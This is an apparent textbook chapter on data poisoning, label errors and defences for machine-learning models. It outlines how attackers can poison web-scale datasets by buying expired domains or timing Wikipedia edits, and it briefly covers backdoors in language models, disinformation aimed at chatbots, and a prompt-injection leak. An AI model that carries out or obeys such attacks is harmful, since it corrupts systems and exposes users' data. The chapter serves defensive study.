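The trusted set can be small and imperfect. When Jo and colleagues cut their Waterbirds reference set from 599 images to about 60, worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.8%. They changed no other settings and still selected models on the full validation set of 1,199 images, so the method used more than 60 trusted labels in total. With 30% of the reference labels flipped, accuracy was still 82.5%, even though about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" were really landbirds.

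People can also review the examples that the training method discounted. In the dataset of 1,000, they would check 50 examples, restore the 20 rare ones and correct the 30 wrong labels so that those examples are useful too. At one minute each, this takes under an hour. Reviewing 5% of a million images at the same rate would take more than 800 hours.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they were wrong 18% of the time, as the individual workers who relabelled CIFAR-10 were, they would reject about 4 of the 20 rare examples and approve about 5 of the 30 wrong labels. A second opinion on disputed cases would catch some of these mistakes. Wrong labels that the model fits well would never reach the reviewers, so a random sample of the examples that kept their full weight is also worth checking.

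## What is known about errors and attacks in real data

A threat model for a real system needs evidence about how many labels are wrong and what an attacker can do, both of which the researcher chooses in an experiment. Label errors are fairly easy to count because people can recheck the examples, but attacks are much harder to count because attackers hide them and victims rarely disclose them.

### Label errors in standard datasets

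Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used datasets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used Confident Learning, the detector described earlier, to flag suspicious labels. For each flagged example, five Mechanical Turk workers then chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both, or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

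| Dataset | Content | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures, 100 classes | 5.85% |
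| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues call this a lower bound, because nobody checked the labels that the detector passed. The detector will miss an error if the model has learned to make the same mistake as the annotators.

Some of these errors are debatable. A majority of workers preferred the model's suggestion in 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet cases, just under 3% of all the images. In another 597, they saw both objects in the picture, so the recorded label was incomplete rather than wrong. For most of the errors in the film reviews, the workers couldn't agree on an answer.

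These rates are far below the 40% often used in experiments with flipped labels. They come from widely used and examined public datasets, so a company's own data may well be worse. Error rates also depend heavily on the labelling process. Individual workers on CIFAR-10N made errors at more than 30 times the rate estimated here for the published CIFAR-10 test labels. Northcutt and colleagues also found that most of the errors were systematic confusions rather than random noise.

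Correcting or removing the errors did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. On the mislabelled images alone, larger networks agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often, because they had learned the annotators' habits. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that on corrected ImageNet labels, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. They advise anyone choosing between models on noisy data to correct at least the test labels first.

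### What practitioners fear and what they report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and asked which single attack would hurt them most. Poisoning was the most common answer, given by ten. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, so the sample probably overstates how worried organisations are in general.

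Many business and technology leaders still worry about data poisoning. According to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026), the consultancy PwC surveyed 3,934 such leaders between May and July 2026, and more than half of those asked about AI-enabled attacks put data poisoning in their top five.

The results of surveys on how much practitioners worry about attacks on machine learning depend partly on who answers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found that practitioners who already knew about such attacks worried about them more. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report a similar link between worry and a background in security, but surveyed only 12 people.

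In the 2022 survey, 24 of 139 practitioners said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only two described poisoning. One account was vague. The other practitioner wrote that a partner company's employees, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. A third practitioner described a problem that only looked like poisoning, in which a badly configured filter had let one family of malware dominate the training data.

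By contrast, Mitchell (2025) reports in *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning attacks* that 26% of the 3,001 security managers polled by the compliance company IO said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* says people had previously thought such attacks more theoretical than widespread.

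Poisoning may have become more common between the two surveys, but the IO figure is better evidence of what security managers believe than of how often poisoning happens. The percentage alone doesn't show how respondents ruled out an ordinary data fault, and false alarms can easily make up most of the reports. Suppose attackers poisoned 1% of organisations and half of those noticed, while 5% of the others mistook a faulty data feed for an attack. About 5.5% of organisations would then report poisoning, and about nine in ten of those reports would be wrong.

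Headline figures for "AI incidents" are even less informative about poisoning. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'* reports on a survey of 1,042 professionals, published in May 2026 by the security company Check Point. The survey's three categories of incident were unauthorised use of AI tools, AI-generated content used in attacks, and leaks of sensitive data through AI services.

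### How much training data outsiders can reach

An attacker needs access, and organisations can report who has it more reliably than they can report hidden attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. About 72% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data were publicly accessible. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, and a backdoor attack normally requires both.

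A closed dataset can still contain material from the open web that an attacker could have altered before collection. About 30% of the practitioners used no public data, and another 20% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources.

Research papers tend to assume that attackers have much more access. Of the 16 poisoning papers that Cinà and colleagues reviewed, in 13 the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three even more. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, and an attacker could alter only part of that data, because nobody controls every public source a company uses. For most of these organisations, the experiments with 1% to 3% planted data are a better guide than those with 20% or 40%.

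Nearly half the practitioners also fine-tuned models they got from someone else. An attacker could have planted a backdoor in such a model beforehand, and a robust loss applied during fine-tuning could not discount the examples that caused it, because they would not be in the fine-tuning data.

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so the sample is not random. Most of the companies were headquartered in Europe or North America.

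### Buying part of a web dataset

Until 2023, much of the research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get examples into a very large dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how that might happen in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. When a website's domain name expires, anybody can buy it and serve different pictures at the old addresses.

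The researchers found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. To test whether this was enough to do harm, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the way they intended in 60% of cases. A similar attack made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90% of cases.

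Attackers can also get malicious text into training data through Wikipedia. Its operators publish copies of the whole encyclopedia, and the articles are copied in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the published copy keeps the edit even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimate, ignoring obstacles such as account bans, that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way.

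They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the domain attack. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, the only suspicious domain belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains hosted images that had changed, so they checked a sample of a few thousand and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large, crude attack of this kind, but the sample could have missed a small one.

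In response, the maintainers of six datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. The check stops the domain attack completely, but it also rejects pictures with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online from the older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who turns on the check loses about 60% of the available pictures. Three large datasets released later in 2023 came without hashes.

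A hash also certifies only that a picture has not changed since the maintainer recorded it. If the picture was already poisoned, it passes.

### Documented cases of manipulation

The best-documented training-time attack is still the campaign against Gmail's spam filter in late 2017 and early 2018, because the account comes from Google, which ran the filter and could see the false reports arriving.

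Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse itself. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) classifies this as poisoning through a feedback loop, and Kakkad and colleagues write that the bot retrained itself on the harmful tweets. The manipulation was public, but it is less certain that it worked through retraining, because a chatbot can repeat abuse from the current conversation without any change to its parameters.

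Some people now poison data openly, as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a loose online movement whose members want to fill the web with misleading text for AI companies to collect. Artists use tools such as Nightshade, which alters pictures in ways people hardly notice, making them harder for a model to learn from. The article gives no measured effect on a commercial model and points out that AI companies filter their data.

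The artist's goal matters when choosing a defence. If a robust loss discounts the altered pictures, the model learns little from them. This defeats an artist who wants to damage the model, but suits one who only wants to stop it from learning from their work.

Propaganda is another motive. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. The study describes a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites linked to the network.

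### Training or retrieval

Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can cite a page that went online after training ended. A chatbot that links to a propaganda site has probably retrieved it in a search, so the link doesn't show that anyone poisoned the model's training data.

One way to investigate is to ask the same question with web search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it likely came from retrieval. If it remains, the model probably learned it in training, though perhaps from other sites that repeated it.

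An operator can block a website from a chatbot's search results immediately, but a claim the model has learned may persist until someone retrains or corrects it. Retrieval also exposes a chatbot to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the chatbot will read. ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which such instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account.

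### Attacks that leave no record

A successful backdoor can leave clean accuracy unchanged, so the victim may have no reason to investigate. Public records therefore over-represent attacks that failed or were meant to be seen. The AI Incident Database held 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). It relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it is likely to include an abusive chatbot but unlikely to include a fraud detector that approves one criminal's payments unnoticed.

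HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and published the results in March. Of those surveyed, 53% admitted withholding reports of breaches for fear of a backlash, and 31% did not know whether they had had an AI security breach in the past year. Many organisations would also be unprepared to investigate a breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* reports that 71% of organisations in a 2026 survey had never rehearsed a response to an AI incident.

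The small number of confirmed poisoning cases is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare, and no evidence that it is common. An organisation can learn more by finding out who supplies and labels each part of its training data, and whether anyone could change the data after the last check.

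## Other defences and the threats each one covers

A defender can also restrict access to the data, screen the data, inspect the finished model or prepare it for altered inputs. Vassilev and colleagues list the mitigations researchers have proposed for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Mitigations | Limits they note |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Data sanitization, trimmed losses, voting ensembles, noise added during training | Performance monitoring usually reveals the attack, but late |
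| Targeted poisoning | Access control, data sanitization, provenance and integrity checks, differential privacy | Very hard to defend against; privacy can lower accuracy |
| Backdoor poisoning | Data sanitization, trigger reconstruction, model inspection and repair, certified defences | Mostly designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers |
| Model poisoning | Filtering of updates, gradient clipping, differential privacy | Determined attackers get past the filters |
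| Evasion | Adversarial training, randomized smoothing, formal verification | Lower accuracy and more computing |

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. The usual setting is federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server.

### Access control and provenance records

Access control limits who can add or change training data. A provenance record lists where each item came from and who labelled it, often with a hash to reveal later changes. Both measures can stop attacks that a statistical filter would miss, because they don't depend on planted examples looking unusual.

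They require control over the whole route from the source to the training run, which is difficult if the public supplies the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident involving VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. Somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the service began to misclassify that family. Ordinary access rules would not have helped, because the platform exists to accept submissions.

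Strict checks also leave less data to train on, as the hash checks on web images did.

Provenance records are also useful after an attack. Poison forensics traces a model's faulty behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. If the records show who supplied those examples, the defender can check everything else from the same source.

### Screening the data

Most sanitization methods look for examples that differ from the rest of their class. For neural networks, they often compare internal activations instead of raw inputs. One method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and removes the examples furthest along it, much as SEVER does with gradients. The defender needs the whole training set and a network already trained on it, which adds a training run.

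Vassilev and colleagues write that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, because a small, stealthy attack leaves less to detect. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review and test of backdoor defences, reports results that don't fit this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate (the share of inputs with a trigger that get the attacker's answer) after spectral signatures was 41% with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 95% with 20% poisoned.

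The two findings are compatible. More planted examples also make the backdoor stronger. Abad and colleagues ran every defence at its default settings, and a filter set to remove few examples will leave most of a large attack in place.

Coordinated planted examples can evade a filter by resembling one another, as the attacks on spam and review classifiers showed. Filters can also miss clean-label attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a test on malware classifiers in which spectral signatures and a related clustering method both failed against a clean-label backdoor.

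### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy puts on any one record's influence also applies to planted records. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record. For every set of possible models $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a privacy setting, not a contamination fraction, and smaller values are stricter. Applying the inequality $k$ times shows that an attacker who changes $k$ records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that approves a particular fraudulent payment, then with $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten planted records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor for ten records is about 22,000, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it useless.

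The usual method for neural networks changes each training step:

1. Compute every example's gradient separately.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length.
3. Average the gradients and add random noise.

Unlike the Huber loss, the second step caps the influence of records with extreme inputs, because it shortens the whole gradient. It also doesn't require the training code to flag suspicious examples.

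To use this approach, the defender has to control the training procedure. Its guarantee covers availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning, as long as the attacker changes few enough records. Cinà and colleagues list tests of the approach against all three.

Accuracy can drop considerably, as it did on the photographs of house numbers. Computing a separate gradient for every example also takes more time or memory than computing only the average.

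The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of planted records grows. For the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the language models, keeping the factor down to 2.7 would require $\varepsilon=0.004$, which would take so much noise that the model might learn very little. An attack may still fail when the bound is weak, because the noise and the shortened gradients may disrupt it.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

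A company that downloads a trained model may never see the training data. It can still try to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself. Neural Cleanse, the first method of this kind, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give one particular answer to almost any image. For a candidate class $t$ and clean images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\,x_i+m\,p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

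The pattern $p$ replaces part of each image, and the mask $m$ determines where and how strongly. The last term penalises large masks. Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class and compares the results. If nine classes need a patch of around 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is probably the attacker's target.

This takes one search per class, so a model with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 searches, though later versions are faster. The method also assumes that a trigger is a small pattern in a fixed place, so it can miss a trigger spread faintly across the whole image. Natural triggers such as the tennis ball can cause false alarms.

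Model inspection only checks whether a model contains a backdoor. One method trains thousands of small models, some with backdoors and some without, and then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs. It works for images, speech, tables and text, but training 3,000 models at five minutes each would take more than ten days on one machine. The classifier may also miss a backdoor unlike those it trained on.

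If the inspection finds a backdoor, the defender can prune the network or retrain it on clean data. Neither is possible when the model is available only as an online service. The only option Cinà and colleagues give for that case is to screen inputs at the time of use. One method overlays other pictures on an input and checks whether the model's answer changes. The model soon stops recognising a genuine picture of a cat, but a trigger may still produce the attacker's answer.

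### Fifty defences against one kind of trigger

Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defences into six families and recorded which attacks each was tested against in its original paper. About fifty were tested against backdoors with a patch trigger, but only eleven against semantic triggers, which are natural features such as sunglasses or a smile.

The survey found even fewer tests against bilevel attacks, in which the attacker computes planted examples by working out what model they would produce. One defence had been tested against bilevel targeted attacks and one against bilevel backdoors with a patch. None had been tested against clean-label bilevel attacks meant to degrade the whole model. These are counts of tests, so a defence may work against an attack that nobody has tried on it.

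Later surveys widen the range of attacks more than the range of defences. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add attacks on each stage of training a large language model but deliberately leave out defences. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that attacks can affect one another. For example, poisoning can make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, and a backdoor can make a model harder to copy.

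Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. They found that 73% of the defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, although they write in their introduction that such tests almost never happen. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. The table gives average results on CIFAR-100, in percent. PDB trains the model with a harmless backdoor that the defender adds, intended to override the attacker's. NAD retrains a finished model, using a copy fine-tuned on clean data as a guide.

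| Defence | When it acts | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 12.6 | 12.3 | 22.7 |
| Spectral signatures | During training | 69.1 | 57.9 | 63.5 |
| PDB | During training | 71.6 | 64.8 | 36.7 |
| NAD | After training | 68.3 | 64.5 | 33.2 |

The ranking reverses on ImageNet. Metasift, which ruined the model on CIFAR-100, was the only defence that worked, with clean accuracy of about 71% and an attack success rate below 1%. NAD reduced clean accuracy to almost zero, and PDB did not finish within ten hours. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which treats a very low loss as suspicious, also ruined clean accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy fell from 80% without an attack to 18% when a fifth of the data was poisoned.

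Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved many of these results. But a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack has little basis for tuning, so results from the default settings may be a fair guide to practice. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing in total, or about an hour and a half each.

### Adversarial training

None of the defences so far prepares a model trained on clean data for altered inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have defeated many proposed defences against evasion, including 13 in one study, and name three approaches that have held up. Adversarial training is the most widely used of them. Instead of minimising the loss on each training image $x$, it minimises the worst loss within a permitted change $d$:

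$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert d\rVert\le r}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+d;\theta),y_i)$$

The training code approximates the inner maximum by making several small adjustments to the image, each of which raises the loss, and then trains on the altered image with the correct label. With ten adjustments, each training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

The permitted change is usually limited in one of two ways. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to 8 levels out of 255. An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

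*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives their accuracy in percent. Accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for models whose exact architecture also has a published result from ordinary training.

| Dataset and limit | Average, clean | Average, under attack | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under attack | Clean accuracy lost |
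|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

The losses are approximate because the figures for ordinary training come from other publications with different training recipes. About a quarter of the models in the first row also trained on extra data, which may hide some of the loss. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

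Small networks do worse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists an established method that reaches 54.1% clean accuracy and 25.2% under attack on CIFAR-100. Bunzel gives 72.9% for the same type of network with ordinary training, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by about 19 points, and the network still misclassifies about three in four attacked images.

### Protection against one change but not another

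The two limits on CIFAR-10 permit quite different attacks. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an overall change of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

This is about 3.5 times the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. But an attacker under the $\ell_2$ limit can change a single value by 127 levels, 16 times what the $\ell_\infty$ limit permits. Training a model against one kind of change therefore leaves out the most extreme changes of the other kind. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten CIFAR-10 models from a leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between kinds of perturbation.

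Real attackers may not stay within either limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimised pixel changes. In another case, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition check, and a threat model that allows only small pixel changes would not cover this attack.

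### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can prove that a prediction will not change. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common answer. The noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input value. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. The smoothed prediction then stays the same for every change to the input with an $\ell_2$ size below

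$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28.

The formula comes from asking how badly an attacker could damage the vote with a change $d$ of size $r$:

1. The change moves the centre of the noisy copies from $x$ to $x+d$.
2. The winning answer covers some region of inputs, and noisy copies centred on $x$ fall in it with probability $p$. The worst region for the defender is the one that keeps the least probability after the move.
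3. For a point $z$, the ratio of the new probability density to the old one is $\exp\big((d\cdot(z-x)-r^2/2)/\sigma^2\big)$. It rises steadily in the direction of $d$, so the worst region is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $d$.
4. To have probability $p$ before the move, this region must extend $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ beyond $x$ in the direction of $d$.
5. After the move, the boundary is only $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)-r$ beyond the new centre, so the vote share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$.
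6. This stays above one half, and the answer keeps its majority, as long as $r<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With $\sigma=0.5$, a vote share of 60% certifies a radius of 0.13, 90% certifies 0.64 and 99% certifies 1.16. Doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius at each vote share, but noisier images are harder to classify, so the vote shares usually fall.

The defender does not know the true value of $p$ and has to estimate a lower limit from a finite number of votes. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 99.3%, which caps the radius at about $2.5\sigma$. Each such certificate requires 1,000 runs of the classifier.

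An ordinary classifier is inaccurate on noisy images, so the basic method requires special training. Denoised smoothing avoids this by putting a noise-removing model in front of a ready-made classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the certificate still holds because the proof applies to the two models combined as one classifier. A diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, can do the denoising, but using many steps makes every vote slower.

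*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested this approach on 250 ImageNet images, using a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. Repeating the noise removal five times and taking a vote increased certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

Certificates of this kind are too small to cover some common threats. Researchers routinely test ImageNet models against $\ell_\infty$ attacks that change each input value by up to 4/255. A typical input has 224 × 224 × 3 values, so such an attack can produce an $\ell_2$ change of about 6.1. With $\sigma=1$ and 1,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius is about 2.5.

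### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a network gives the same answer for every input in a specified set. The proof uses the network's arithmetic, so the defender needs the full model. One approach replaces each input value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network. For example, if one value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the chosen class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

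As in Abstract Gradient Training, the intervals can be too wide. If $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, plain interval arithmetic puts $x-x$ between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

Exact solvers avoid this by treating each unit's active and inactive states as separate cases. With 100 undecided units, there are up to $2^{100}$ combinations. Good solvers skip most of them, but exact verification is still practical only for small networks. Vassilev and colleagues add that verification tools support only certain mathematical operations.

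A proof about altered inputs does not protect against poisoning, because the model may have learned from planted data to give the same wrong answer throughout the permitted set. Cinà and colleagues also cite an attack that used poisoned training data to shrink the certified radius of a model trained to resist evasion.

### Coverage, cost and gaps

The first row is for comparison with the other defences.

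| Technique | Threat covered | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust or trimmed loss | Random label errors; poisoning that fits badly | Accuracy on rare inputs | Backdoors, adaptive poisoning, evasion |
| Access control and provenance | Tampering by people without permission | Staff time and rejected data, up to 60% in one web dataset | Bad data from approved or public sources |
| Data sanitization | Planted examples that stand out | Lost good examples, often an extra training run | Coordinated and clean-label attacks |
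| Differential privacy | Any poisoning with few examples | About 10 points in one older test, slower training | Attacks with many examples |
| Trigger reconstruction | Backdoors with a small, fixed trigger | One search per class | Spread-out or natural triggers |
| Model inspection | Backdoors similar to known ones | Thousands of extra models for one method | Unfamiliar backdoors |
| Adversarial training | Evasion within the limit used in training | 4 to 14 points of clean accuracy on average, about 11 times the gradient computations with ten steps | Other kinds of change, poisoning |
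| Randomized smoothing | Input changes with a small $\ell_2$ size | About 1,000 runs per certificate, lower accuracy | Larger changes, poisoning |
| Formal verification | Every input in a specified set | Rises steeply with network size | Large networks, inputs outside the set, poisoning |

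## Choosing a technique from a threat model

Every defence has gaps, but they only matter if the threat to a particular system falls into one of them. It therefore makes sense to start with the system and choose the technique later:

1. State what needs protecting and what harm a failure would cause.
2. Describe who could interfere, including their goal, access, knowledge and budget.
3. Decide whether the likely fault is random, systematic or adaptive.
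4. Strike out techniques whose assumptions fail in this setting.
5. Price the others in clean accuracy, accuracy on rare groups and computing.
6. Check whether the chosen defences interfere with one another.
7. Test the defended system by attacking it.
8. Monitor the system, and return to step 2 when access changes.

The OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, also begins with an analysis of the risks. It sorts threats by whether they arise during development, through use of the model or from attacks on the running system. It suggests adding more clean training data as one control against poisoning. This can help if the damage depends on the proportion of planted data, but it made no noticeable difference in the language-model experiments with 250 planted documents.

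### Describing the attacker's budget

A threat model can state the attacker's budget as a fraction of the dataset or as a count of examples. Suppose an attacker can plant 500 examples in a dataset of 50,000. If the team records this as 1% and the dataset later grows to 500,000, a trimmed loss set to 1% will drop 5,000 examples even though the attacker can still plant only 500. A fraction suits a network of sensors, where one security flaw may expose a share of all the devices, while a count suits web pages or user accounts, which an attacker has to obtain one at a time.

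The budget should also include how much each record can change. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker may prefer many small changes to a few large ones, because a defender who notices the attack can discard the training set. The attacker has less reason to hide if the defender has no replacement data.

Rechecking a few hundred labels can help separate random errors from systematic ones. Suppose a team rechecks 400 labels and finds 20 mistakes, 15 of them by an annotator who supplied a quarter of the labels. If errors were random, that annotator would have made about five.

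No such sample can rule out an adaptive attacker. It is safer to assume there is one if an outsider would gain from a particular mistake, can get data into the training set and can observe the model's answers.

### Striking out techniques

A team can rule out techniques that require access it lacks. According to eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, a textbook chapter that draws on the NIST taxonomy, data sanitization requires the training data and sometimes a clean validation set, while robust training requires control of the training process but no clean validation data.

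Other techniques need information about the errors. TRIM, for example, needs to be given the share of the data that is contaminated. eCampusOntario also describes a defence against label flipping that gives an example the most common label among its nearest neighbours, provided enough of them agree. This can work when a few flipped labels are scattered through a large class, but in a small group where most labels are wrong, it would replace the correct ones.

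A technique may still be useful when the assumptions behind its guarantee fail. For example, the theorem on symmetric losses does not cover the errors that human labellers typically make, but these losses can remain candidates because they improved accuracy in experiments with human labels.

### Pricing what is left

Suppose a standard model scores 94% when its training data are clean and 80% when they are contaminated. A robust model scores 92% and 90%. If the probability of contamination is $p$, their expected accuracies in percent are

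$$94(1-p)+80p = 94-14p \qquad\text{and}\qquad 92(1-p)+90p = 92-2p$$

The robust model wins when $12p > 2$, which means when contamination is more likely than one in six. In general, if a defence costs $c$ points on clean data and gains $g$ points on contaminated data, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With $c=2$ and $g=10$, this again gives one in six. A team doesn't need a precise estimate of $p$ to use the result. If its guesses range from 1% to 10%, the standard model is the better choice across the whole range, but if they range from 5% to 40%, better information about the data is worth getting.

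Average accuracy gives little weight to harm to rare groups. Suppose the robust model is 12 points less accurate than the standard one on a group that makes up 5% of cases, whether or not the data are contaminated. This gap lowers its average accuracy by 0.6 points. If the team considers mistakes in this group five times as serious as others, it should subtract another 2.4 points from the robust model's score in both situations. Then $c$ rises to 4.4, $g$ falls to 7.6, and the break-even probability rises to 37%.

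A team comparing defences can either weigh the computing each one requires against its benefits or set a limit on it. A limit of twice the usual training time would rule out adversarial training with ten adjustments per step, however accurate the resulting model.

### When the attacker reacts

This calculation treats the probability of contamination and the accuracy of each model as fixed. That is reasonable when the contamination comes from tired annotators, whose mistakes don't depend on the loss function. But an attacker may respond to the defence by designing a better attack, or by attacking only when the attack is likely to work.

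The table adds an adaptive attack and a third option, training normally but only on data from vetted sources. The percentages are again invented.

| Option | Clean data | Familiar attack | Adaptive attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Robust loss | 92 | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Vetted data only | 91 | 86 | 85 | 85 |

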